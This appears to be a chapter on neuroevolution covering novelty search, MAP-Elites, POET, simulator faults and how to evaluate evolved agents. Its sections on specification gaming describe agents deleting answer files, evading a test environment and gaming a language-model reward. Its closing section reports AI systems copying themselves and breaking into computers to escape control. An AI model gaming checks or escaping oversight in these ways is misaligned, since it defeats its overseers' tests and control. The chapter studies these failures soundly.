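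A local peak is a genotype that small mutations only make worse, although better genotypes exist elsewhere. Suppose a robot has one weight, and its fitness is 50 when the weight is 1. Fitness falls to 20 at a weight of 2, climbs back to 50 at 2.5, and reaches 100 at 3. To improve on a weight of 1, a single mutation has to increase it by more than 1.5. With a mutation strength of 1, about 7% of mutations do this, but with a strength of 0.1 practically none do. Stronger mutation doesn't work well for larger networks, because a big random change to every weight nearly always lowers fitness.

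Loss of diversity leaves the whole population in one small part of the landscape. In a population of 100 that keeps its best 20, suppose one robot and all its descendants outscore the rest. It will have about five descendants in the next generation and 25 in the one after that, and then they will make up the whole population. Even if all robots are equally good, chance alone will leave only one robot's descendants after about 40 generations on average. Crossover can then combine only similar genotypes. NEAT slows this loss of diversity by dividing the population into species.

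Deception means that following higher fitness leads away from the best solution. Suppose a lamp is 10 metres north of the robot's starting point, and the robot scores higher the closer it finishes to the lamp. A wall 8 metres north of the start blocks the way. It extends 4 metres to each side, and a side wall runs 5 metres south from each end, forming a dead end. A robot that drives straight at the lamp stops 2 metres from it. A robot that drives around the outside and runs out of time level with the back wall, 5 metres to the side, finishes 5.4 metres from the lamp. The second robot has covered two-thirds of a route that reaches the lamp, but it scores lower than the robot stuck in the dead end.

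Restarting with a new random population can solve the problem of a local peak, since the new population may start near a better peak. It helps less with deception, because the slope leads to the dead end from most starting points. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use "deceptive" more broadly, for any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. That would include the lamp in the next room, where the scores are uninformative but not misleading.

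Experimenters often try to avoid both problems by setting a series of easier tasks that lead up to the real one. This requires them to know the intermediate steps, which may look nothing like the goal. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone pulls their fingers apart. To get free, they first have to push their fingers together. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious the goal, the less a fitness function helps in reaching it. If so, general intelligence is an especially bad target, because nobody knows what an agent halfway there would do.

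### Searching for new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley's remedy, novelty search, ignores fitness and selects agents for doing something new. The experimenter first decides how to describe behaviour in numbers. In their maze experiments, a robot's behaviour was simply the position where it finished. The program compares this with the behaviour of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were very unusual when they first appeared. An agent's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

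ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ))

Here *x* is the agent's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours on record, and dist is the distance between two behaviours. If *k* is 3 and the robot outside the wall finishes 3, 4 and 5 metres from the three nearest finishing points, its novelty is 4. A robot in the crowded dead end, with three neighbours 10 centimetres away, has a novelty of 0.1. (Lehman and Stanley used squared distances, which widen the gap.) The robot outside the wall is more likely to reproduce, although it finished farther from the lamp. Because the archive records past behaviours, the population can't earn high scores by returning to places it has already visited.

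Lehman and Stanley compared selection by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and at random. All three versions used NEAT with the same settings, and each run could use up to 250,000 fitness evaluations. The table shows how many runs found a robot that reached the goal:

| Basis of selection | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
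| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search was about three times faster than selection by fitness. On the hard maze, selecting the robots closest to the goal was no better than selecting robots at random. The paper is inconsistent about the figure for fitness on the hard maze, giving 3 at first and 4 in a later passage.

Novelty search also helped a simulated two-legged robot learn to walk. Random controllers mostly fall over, and a fitness function based on distance can favour those that fall the farthest. Novelty search rewards each new way of falling until the robot can only do something new by staying upright. Over 50 runs, the best walker from each run covered an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds with novelty search, compared with 2.88 metres with selection by distance. The best overall covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with selection by distance.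 Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with an average of 88 connections instead of 273.

The maze results are evidence against one fitness function, the straight-line distance to the goal. Someone with a map of the maze could score robots by the length of the route remaining, and that score would not be deceptive. For an unsolved problem, nobody knows the steps to a solution, so nobody can score progress this way. The experimenters also helped novelty search by using finishing position to describe behaviour, since the task is to finish at a particular position.

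### Too many ways to be new

One objection to novelty search is that there may be far too many new behaviours to try. If behaviour has two independent features with ten levels each, there are 100 kinds of behaviour, but with six such features there are a million, most of them probably useless. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) notes that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large.

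In one of several tests of this, Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and selection by fitness in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. A robot in a closed maze usually has to learn to steer around walls to reach somewhere new, but with the two walls gone it only has to drive away in a slightly different direction from the others.

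Novelty search also did worse when behaviour was described poorly. When the program recorded only a robot's distance from the goal, the search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs. Robots that finished equally far from the goal on opposite sides of a wall counted as the same, so a robot on the right route could score low for novelty because others had finished at the same distance in a dead end.

However, a long description did not cause the same trouble. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times, which gave 400 numbers per robot, novelty search still solved the maze without a significant loss of speed. A robot can't jump from place to place, so most combinations of those numbers are impossible. A very coarse description also worked. With the maze divided into only 16 squares, the search took about three times as long but still did much better than selection by fitness.

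The length of the behaviour description therefore seems to matter less than whether an agent can keep producing new behaviour without learning anything. That possibility is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to reach general intelligence this way. A program that writes text could produce new strings of letters forever without one of them making sense, and nobody knows how to describe behaviour so that only interesting novelties count.

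### Keeping the best of every kind

Quality-diversity search reduces the problem by selecting for performance again, but only among agents that behave similarly. Speed, for example, is a fairer way to compare two bears than to compare a bear with a butterfly.

The best-known method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune describe in these steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance and a few features of interest. Divide each feature into ranges, so that together they form a grid of cells.
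2. Create some random genotypes, test them, and record the performance and features of each.
3. Put each genotype in the cell that matches its features. If two belong in the same cell, keep the one that performs better.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its genotype by mutation, crossover or both.
5. Test the copy and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant, which it then replaces.
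6. Return to step 4 until the computing budget runs out.

For the lamp behind the wall, the cells could be one-metre squares of floor, and performance could be the charge left in the robot's battery. A robot that finishes outside the wall then occupies its own square, so no robot in the dead end can displace it. Its offspring may get a little farther and fill the next square. Over many steps, the population spreads around the wall, and the robots within each square become more efficient.

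Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small networks that take eight pixels as input and detect whether there is an object in both the left half and the right half. The grid sorted the networks by a measure that increases with the length of their connections, and by how clearly each network divides into separate parts. Across 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, or an earlier method that combines novelty with local competition.

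It also found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, which searched only for the best network. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four good networks, and the lineages had often taken long routes through different parts of the grid. A search that kept only the current best networks could easily have lost some of those ancestors. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to repeat the experiments.

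The size of the space remains a problem. Six features with ten ranges each would give a million cells, and the program needs at least one fitness evaluation to fill each one. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, acknowledge that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. They suggest that the best solutions in different cells probably have similar genotypes, and that a search could use this similarity to run faster. MAP-Elites remains practical mainly because a person picks a few features that seem important, but nobody has a reliable list of such features for general intelligence.

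### Evolving the obstacle course along with the walker

Novelty search and MAP-Elites usually work in a world that stays the same, so eventually the agents have tried most of what it allows. POET, which Clune regards as a first step towards generating environments automatically, changes the world as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used it to evolve obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a network with 2,804 weights including biases. The search works like this:

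1. Start with flat ground and a walker with random weights.
2. Improve every walker on its own course with an evolution strategy.
3. From time to time, copy some courses whose walkers score at least 200, and change the obstacles slightly. Keep a new course only if the walker it starts with scores between 50 and 300 there, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. Give priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
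4. From time to time, test walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than a course's own walker, immediately or after one update, a copy of the visitor takes over.
5. When there are too many courses, remove the oldest.

One lineage shows why the exchange in step 4 matters. A walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch, which was a local peak. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, so it gradually learned to stand up and jump. The upright walker then moved back to the flat course and replaced the crouching one. After further training it scored 349, while the crouching walker reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

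POET solved courses that the same evolution strategy could not solve directly. A course counted as solved if the walker reached the end with a score of at least 230. Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, one with wide gaps, one with rough ground and one with high stumps. They trained new walkers from random weights, five times per course. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to go forward and then stand still in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling reduced the score by 100 points.

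Making the course gradually harder was not enough either. Wang and colleagues started new walkers on flat ground and increased the difficulty step by step towards that of a course POET had solved. This often worked for the easiest group of target courses but failed for the harder ones. The hardest group had gaps at least twice as wide as those in a standard difficult course, and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. Without exchanging walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in that group.

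The comparison favours POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the targets from courses that POET had already solved, and POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course that somebody else picks. They also gave the gradual method only as much computation as POET had spent on the line of courses and walkers leading to each target. That budget excluded the computation POET spent exploring other courses at the same time, which was how it found the line. The results do show that useful steps can come from unexpected places, but POET may not be the most computationally efficient way to solve a given course.

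POET's courses varied less than the word "open-ended" in its full name suggests. Eight numbers, each with a fixed maximum, described every course: the smallest and largest values of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. In the comparison with the gradual method, the program could change only five of these numbers.

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) removed this limit by drawing the ground with a compositional pattern-producing network, the kind of small network that HyperNEAT uses to set weights. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT can keep adding to the network, so it can in principle draw any landscape. The program also needed a new way to recognise an unfamiliar course, since it could no longer compare stump heights. It ran all the walkers on the course and ranked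 them. If walkers that usually did badly now did well, the course probably posed a new kind of challenge.

The number of new courses that the original POET had created and solved stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. The enhanced version was still inventing and solving new courses after 60,000, although it slowed slightly after 30,000. A 60,000-round run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

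Even so, Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced version to run out of new courses that the walker can physically cross. The task also never changed, since the same two-legged body always had to cross uneven ground from left to right. The walker's network could not grow either, and its 2,804 weights are too few to hold much general knowledge, however varied the terrain.

### What natural evolution has that artificial runs lack

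POET is part of an attempt to achieve open-ended evolution, a process that keeps producing new and more complex things for as long as it runs. Natural evolution has done this for billions of years. It produced human intelligence without having intelligence as a goal and without anyone identifying the intermediate steps. A program that worked the same way might avoid deception altogether, because it would have no fixed target.

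Earlier attempts used simulated worlds in which survival and reproduction were the only aims. In Tierra, for example, small computer programs copied themselves and competed for the computer's resources. Some became parasites, and others became immune to them. But Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new.

*Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook by Risi, Tang and colleagues, still describes open-endedness as a challenge for artificial evolution. It compares artificial runs with nature, where populations are very large and selection is often weak. A slightly worse animal may still have offspring, while a program that keeps the best 20 of 100 candidates deletes a slightly worse network immediately. Many natural mutations are also neutral, meaning they don't affect fitness. A large population can carry thousands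 of them, and some may become useful after another mutation or a change in the environment. The population can therefore keep changing when no single mutation improves fitness, and can reach fitter forms without passing through less fit ones.

The chapter suggests that programmers can now imitate this because they have about a million times more computing power than they had a couple of decades ago. So far, this is only a proposal. Shulman and Bostrom expected a programmer repeating evolution to save computation by selecting directly and strongly for intelligence, but much of that saving disappears if open-ended evolution needs huge populations, weak selection and a very long time.

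Mass extinctions may also help. In an experiment the chapter describes, simulated individuals spread over a grid of 401 by 401 cells. Each had only a position and a probability of changing position when it reproduced. At random intervals, averaging 2,500 generations, an extinction killed all but five individuals. The population became about 50% more evolvable than one without extinctions, because the individuals most likely to move filled the empty cells first. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the tendency to move was the only useful trait that could evolve.

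A second experiment used novelty search with two-legged robots, and again the population with extinctions eventually reached more finishing positions than the one without. This is better evidence because the robots had to evolve networks to control their legs. However, finishing in more places does not require more complex behaviour.

Biologists also identify several major transitions in the history of life. Molecules that copied themselves joined into chromosomes, single cells formed many-celled organisms, and some animals formed societies, one of which developed language. Each time, separate individuals joined a group, took on specialised roles and lost the ability to reproduce independently. According to *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, researchers don't fully understand how this happens and have found it very hard to imitate. The closest successes involve abstract mathematical functions and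 games, and fall far short of a major transition in behaviour. The chapter's most promising suggestion is to let agents build lasting things in their environment, such as roads, so that each generation starts in a more complicated world than the last.

An evolutionary run could produce novelty forever without producing anything interesting. Lehman and Stanley give the example of novelty search in a maze, which could keep producing robots that each stop at a slightly different point.

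These methods have improved search on particular tasks. They got robots out of dead ends, found better small networks for recognising patterns, and taught walkers to cross ground that direct training could not prepare them for. They have not produced an agent whose abilities keep broadening. Even when the only task was crossing obstacle courses, the walkers in Enhanced POET tended to specialise, each in its own kind of terrain.

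## When a high score is not what was wanted

A run can also fail while its scores keep rising. In specification gaming, an agent scores well on the fitness function as written but doesn't do what the function's designer wanted.

The light-seeking robot could go wrong like this in several ways. The fitness function is at fault if it scores robots by how bright their sensor readings are, because a robot that parks in front of a shiny wall may then do as well as one that reaches the lamp. The simulator is at fault if its walls let fast robots slip through, because the search will then favour robots that drive through walls. The tests may also differ from the conditions of use. If the lamp stands on the left in every test, a network that always turns left will get full marks, then fail when the lamp is on the right.

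Many documented cases of evolution scoring well without doing what researchers wanted come from one collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018). They asked researchers for stories about evolution surprising them, received 90 submissions and published 32. The collection shows that such cases occur, but not how often, because researchers weren't asked for runs that went as planned.

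### Loopholes in the fitness function

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with simple neural networks driving their joints. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like movement. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some added a somersault to travel farther.

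Falling towers were easy to evolve because every mutation that added height raised the score at once, while a leg was useless until the creature could also move it in the right rhythm. When a tower 10 metres tall topples without slipping, its centre moves about 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over the ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle at the start of the test before measuring its movement.

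Closing one loophole can open another. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah, building on Sims's work, bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw that they were a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung up into the air.

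The same problem occurs when evolution is applied to ordinary computer programs. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Given a sorting program that sometimes failed, it produced one that always returned an empty list. The tests checked whether any numbers were out of order, so an empty list passed. In another experiment, one candidate deleted the files that contained the correct answers, after which it and all the other candidates received perfect scores. The researchers inspected the programs because so many suddenly had perfect scores, and found that they still didn't work. They eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

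A surprising solution isn't always a case of gaming. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connection weights of real two-wheeled robots that had to drive to a light. They wondered whether evolution would find the textbook design, in which each light sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side. Many of the robots instead spun their way to the light in loops, and some backed into it. The spinning robots coped better than the textbook design with high speeds, corners and small differences in hardware. If Watson and Ficici had wanted a robot that faces the light, for example to photograph it, the same behaviour would have been a failure. Whether a solution is a success or a failure therefore can't be judged from the fitness function alone, because it depends on what the function's author wanted.

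### Faults in the simulator

Even with a sensible fitness function, creatures can score highly because of a mistake in the simulated world. When Sims evolved swimming creatures, some of them moved through the water at impossible speeds by twitching small parts of their bodies. The cause was Euler's method, the simplest way to calculate motion. It assumes that a body's speed and the forces on it stay the same during each time step, and recalculates them only at the next one.

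A weight on a frictionless spring shows what goes wrong. Its energy should stay constant, but at each step Euler's method multiplies it by

1 + (ω*h*)²

where *h* is the length of the step and ω (the Greek letter omega) is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of a hundredth of a second and ω = 1, about one swing every six seconds, the energy grows by only 1% in a second. With ω = 10 it grows to 2.7 times its original value. The spring is simpler than a swimming creature, but it shows how fast movement can create energy from nothing. A creature with this free energy outscored those that swam properly, and selection kept it.

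Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different bug. If a creature knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. After Sims fixed both bugs, the creatures evolved ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

Faults can occur in simulated games as well as in simulated physics. For a class competition in 1997, students at the University of Texas wrote programs that played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student evolved a neural network with SANE, one of the methods in the pole-balancing comparison. The network won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their record of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

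In the same year, Robert Feldt evolved control programs, rather than neural networks, for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a ship. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, which made him suspicious because the problem was hard. The programs applied so much force that the number exceeded what the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, when in reality both would have been subjected to a huge force.

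### When the tests differ from use

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn new things without forgetting what they had learned. They showed each network a series of objects and rewarded or punished it for eating them. In every generation they chose at random which objects were poisonous, so that the networks could not evolve to have the answer in their starting weights.

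Some networks did very well with almost no connections, ignoring most of what their sensors detected. Lehman and colleagues explain that the objects had always alternated between food and poison. A network could therefore succeed without identifying any object, by doing the opposite of whatever had been right for the last one. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem because, with equal amounts of food and poison, that rule is then right only half the time.

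Charles Ofria's digital organisms are small computer programs, not neural networks, that copy themselves and run faster if they perform certain tasks. Ofria was studying how they evolve when mutations are very common, and he wanted to keep them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

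Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received those inputs. In the normal environment, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mixture of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ten independent tests would have reduced that to about one in a thousand, but in a population that produces thousands of such mutants, a few would still pass. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting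 any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

Ofria's system deleted fast mutants that replicated quickly under test and spared fast mutants that happened not to, so the latter spread without any organism needing to know that there was a test. Selection favors whatever actually gets agents copied, regardless of why the experimenter set up the test. If a skilled agent and an agent with a trick get the same score, they have the same chance of reproducing, so a good score can't show that the fitness function matched what its author meant. In these experiments, people found out whether it did by watching the creatures, counting the connections or examining the code.

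### The reality gap

A network evolved in a simulator performs worse on a physical robot because the conditions are new to it. This loss of performance is called the reality gap. The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones, partly because real sensors give unreliable readings.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether adding noise to the simulator could help. Their robot, the Khepera, was a cylinder 5.8 centimetres wide with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how the real sensors and motors behaved, fitted equations to the data, and evolved recurrent networks in the resulting simulator. The two tasks were avoiding obstacles and finding a lamp.

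Each run used a population of 64 networks and 1,000 fitness evaluations. For each task, five runs had no noise, five had random errors as large as those measured on the real robot, and five had errors twice as large. Jakobi and colleagues then judged each of the 30 resulting controllers by eye. They gave one score out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and another for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched it:

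| Task | Noise in the simulator | Behaviour in simulation | Match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Realistic | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Finding the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Finding the lamp | Realistic | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Finding the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. Its combined lead of about two points is more than chance would usually produce with ten runs per noise level. The scoring is a greater weakness, because the judges were testing their own simulator, and Husbands and Harvey had already argued in print for realistic noise.

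Individual failures explain the pattern better than the averages do. In a simulation without noise, one robot evolved to avoid obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, which kept it circling the arena. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off course, and it hit things because its network ignored the sensors on one side.

Adding too much noise to the simulator to be safe caused a different failure, because a network could come to depend on it. One network evolved with double noise used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to drive the wheels forwards. In the simulator, random errors sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot advanced. In reality there was less noise, so the robot jittered from side to side, approached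 the lamp very slowly and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of sensors tend to err together, while the usual simulators gave each sensor an independent error. A network can reduce independent errors by averaging its sensors. Averaging eight sensors makes the typical error 2.8 times smaller, but does not reduce an error they all share. When Meeden's simulator included shared errors, evolved behaviour transferred better.

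Researchers have also tried relying less on the simulator. Jakobi later proposed minimal simulations, which model only the features a robot needs for its task and vary everything else randomly so that a network can't depend on it. Other groups evolved networks in simulation, then continued for a few generations on the real robot. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve many different gaits for a simulated six-legged robot. When they damaged the real robot, it tried gaits from this collection and took less than two minutes to find one that worked.

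These methods still require care in choosing where to test. Evolution on real hardware avoids simulator errors, but Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit worked only at the temperature of his laboratory. The Khepera robot was unusually easy to simulate, and Jakobi and colleagues expected their approach to become much less practical for robots with more complicated sensors and surroundings.

### Whether evolution strategies are harder to fool

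These stories might suggest that evolution is especially prone to gaming. Qiu and colleagues, who had found that an evolution strategy beat reinforcement learning on Countdown, argue the opposite. They fine-tuned a language model of 7 billion weights to give shorter answers. Each question came with the shortest correct answer, such as "Red" for a request to name a primary colour. The reward was highest when the model's answer had the same number of characters:

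reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

With this scoring, any three characters score as well as "Red". Models trained with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method, sometimes exploited this by giving short strings of meaningless symbols. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues penalised the GRPO model for departing from its original behaviour. They measured the change by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers and is zero if they agree exactly. The evolution strategy had no such penalty.

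The table gives averages over four runs per setting, leaving out any that gamed the reward. The paper reports rewards on a scale where the best averages are about 0.9:

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Any gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, penalty of 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
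| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

Evolution did at least as well as GRPO on reward while changing the model's behaviour less, and its rewards varied much less from run to run. The evidence that it avoids gaming the reward is weaker, because even if a quarter of evolution runs did so, eight runs would all be clean about 10% of the time. The experiment also covers only one model and one loophole, and a suitable penalty stopped GRPO from exploiting that loophole too.

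Qiu and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from the evolution strategy improving the average score of many perturbed networks, whereas reinforcement learning improves a single one. Suppose a network with one weight can exploit a flaw in the fitness function and score 100, but only if the weight is within 0.01 of a particular value. Otherwise it scores zero. The intended solution scores 90 over a wide range of other values. With σ = 0.1, only about 8% of the perturbed copies of the exploiting network still score 100, so their average is about 8, compared with 90 for the intended solution. A genetic algorithm that keeps only its best network would keep the one that scores 100.

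Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that supports part of this argument. A network of nearly 167,000 weights trained by an evolution strategy withstood random changes to its weights better than a network trained by estimating the gradient at a single point. But averaging over similar solutions protects only against tricks that small changes would spoil. Nearly any tall, rigid body falls over, so averaging over similar bodies would not have removed Sims's towers.

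One of the anecdotes shows that evolution strategies can find a loophole and keep using it. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolution strategy to train a network to play the Atari game Q*bert, and the network exploited two bugs. In one, the player repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, scoring points for each kill without losing a life. In the other, the player finished the first level in a particular way that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly, but the game didn't advance to the next level. This raised the record from about 24,000 points to nearly a million.

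One could test this explanation directly by perturbing the weights of a language model that GRPO had trained to produce nonsense. If the reward fell sharply, the loophole would be as narrow as the explanation requires. If the reward stayed stable, evolution would have avoided gaming for some other reason. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO tries random variations at every step of an answer, which gives it more chances to find a nonsense symbol that is rewarded.

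### Who controls the copying

In most of these experiments, a person chose a goal and a program copied the agents that scored best. Ofria's organisms had no such goal and copied themselves. Those that copied faster became more common unless his test removed them.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) bases a warning about future AI on this difference. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without human control. Ordinary neuroevolution is a breeder scenario, since the light-seeking robot's six weights cannot copy themselves. An ecosystem has no fitness function for people to specify badly, but the agents that survive in it need not be useful to anyone.

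The paper's authors worry that one scenario could turn into the other. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why. Any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Animal breeders have mostly avoided this because the traits they wanted did not help animals escape. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive people and copy itself. According to the release, escape need not take great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts.

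Ofria's experiment supports the general point about imperfect control, because his test selected for organisms that could pass it. But his organisms could already copy themselves, as bacteria can. The argument applies to a breeder's agents only if some of them can affect their own reproduction.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts the distinction but doubts that the danger is close. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he calls the breeder cases domesticated evolution, because people still set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) gives his objection that selection alone does not make AI selfish or dangerous, because the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

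In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour and their tests may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They concede that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

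People may also control only part of the evolutionary process. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers a case in which people control the fitness function by deciding which AI systems get computing resources, but the systems design their successors and so determine how they vary. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable criteria for deciding when a system has become evolvable enough to require special controls.

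Boudry is right that control over reproduction matters, since it allowed Sims to discard his falling towers and start again with a better rule. But that control did not get him what he wanted the first time. Competition can also produce deceptive behaviour while people remain in charge. Sara Mitri and colleagues rewarded small robots for finding food and avoiding poison, and gave each a blue light. In some runs, robots came to treat blue light as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to shine it beside the poison.

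## What an evolved agent's score can show

Suppose the light-seeking robot reaches the lamp without exploiting any loophole in its fitness function or simulator. Its designer might claim that the robot is good at this task, that it would also be good at new tasks, that the method that produced it beats other methods, or that such work leads towards intelligence. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but a single high score can seem to support them all.

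### Why the best score is too high

Suppose that 100 agents each have a true average score of 50, and that luck changes the score on any one test with a standard deviation of 10. If a program tests each agent once, the best score will be about 75 on average, which overstates that agent's true average by about 25 points. A longer search increases the overestimate. Among 20,000 single tests, the best score would be about 90.

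Averaging 25 tests for each agent reduces the standard deviation due to luck to 2, and the best average is then about 55. This takes 25 times as much computation and still leaves the result 5 points too high. Retesting the winner removes the bias, as long as the new tests aren't used to choose it. If the experimenter retests five finalists 25 times each and reports only the highest average, some bias returns, and the reported score will be about 52.

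Real agents also differ in ability. Suppose their true scores vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If each agent is tested once, the best score will average about 78, but the winner's true score will be about 56. If each agent's score is averaged over 25 tests, the best score falls to about 64 and the winner's true score rises to about 62. Averaging therefore makes the winner's score more accurate and the winner itself a better agent.

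The bias can be small. *Towards the Neuroevolution of Low-level artificial general intelligence* (Pontes-Filho, Olsen and colleagues, 2022) tested a method called NAGI, which extends NEAT to networks whose units communicate by brief pulses. An agent starts each lifetime with random weights, which then change by a plasticity rule. In one task, an agent with a single light sensor had to eat or avoid black and white food while the colours that were safe to eat kept changing. After about 100,000 fitness evaluations, the most accurate agent had been right 89.8% of the time. It averaged 88.4% in ten new simulations, so luck had added little to its score.

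Even an accurate score can mislead someone who doesn't know what earns the points. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that is supposed to run. It gets 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 time steps earns nearly 5,000. Earlier papers had used 2,500 and 5,280 points as marks of success, so a humanoid that stood still would easily pass the lower mark and come close to the higher one.

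### Tasks the agent has not met

A program produces its random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same terrain, sensor errors and starting positions. Testing every candidate with the same few seeds makes the comparison fair, but evolution can then produce agents that suit only those seeds. A robot that always starts from the same four places might evolve a turn that works from all four but fails from a fifth. To detect this problem, called overfitting, an experimenter needs seeds that were not used to select the agents or choose the search settings.

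New seeds test an agent on more examples of the same task. Held-out environments are a stronger test because the experimenter keeps some conditions out of the search. Pontes-Filho and colleagues did this when they used NAGI to evolve agents that balance a pole on a cart. The search used poles of lengths 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the later tests used 0.4 and 0.6. The best agent's fitness was 0.999 during the search and averaged 0.874 in ten tests.

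Some of that drop may come from the new pole lengths and some from luck in the original score, which was selected as the best of about 128,000. Retesting the agent on the original poles would separate the two effects. Both new lengths fall between lengths the agent had already encountered, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a pole twice as long as any of those.

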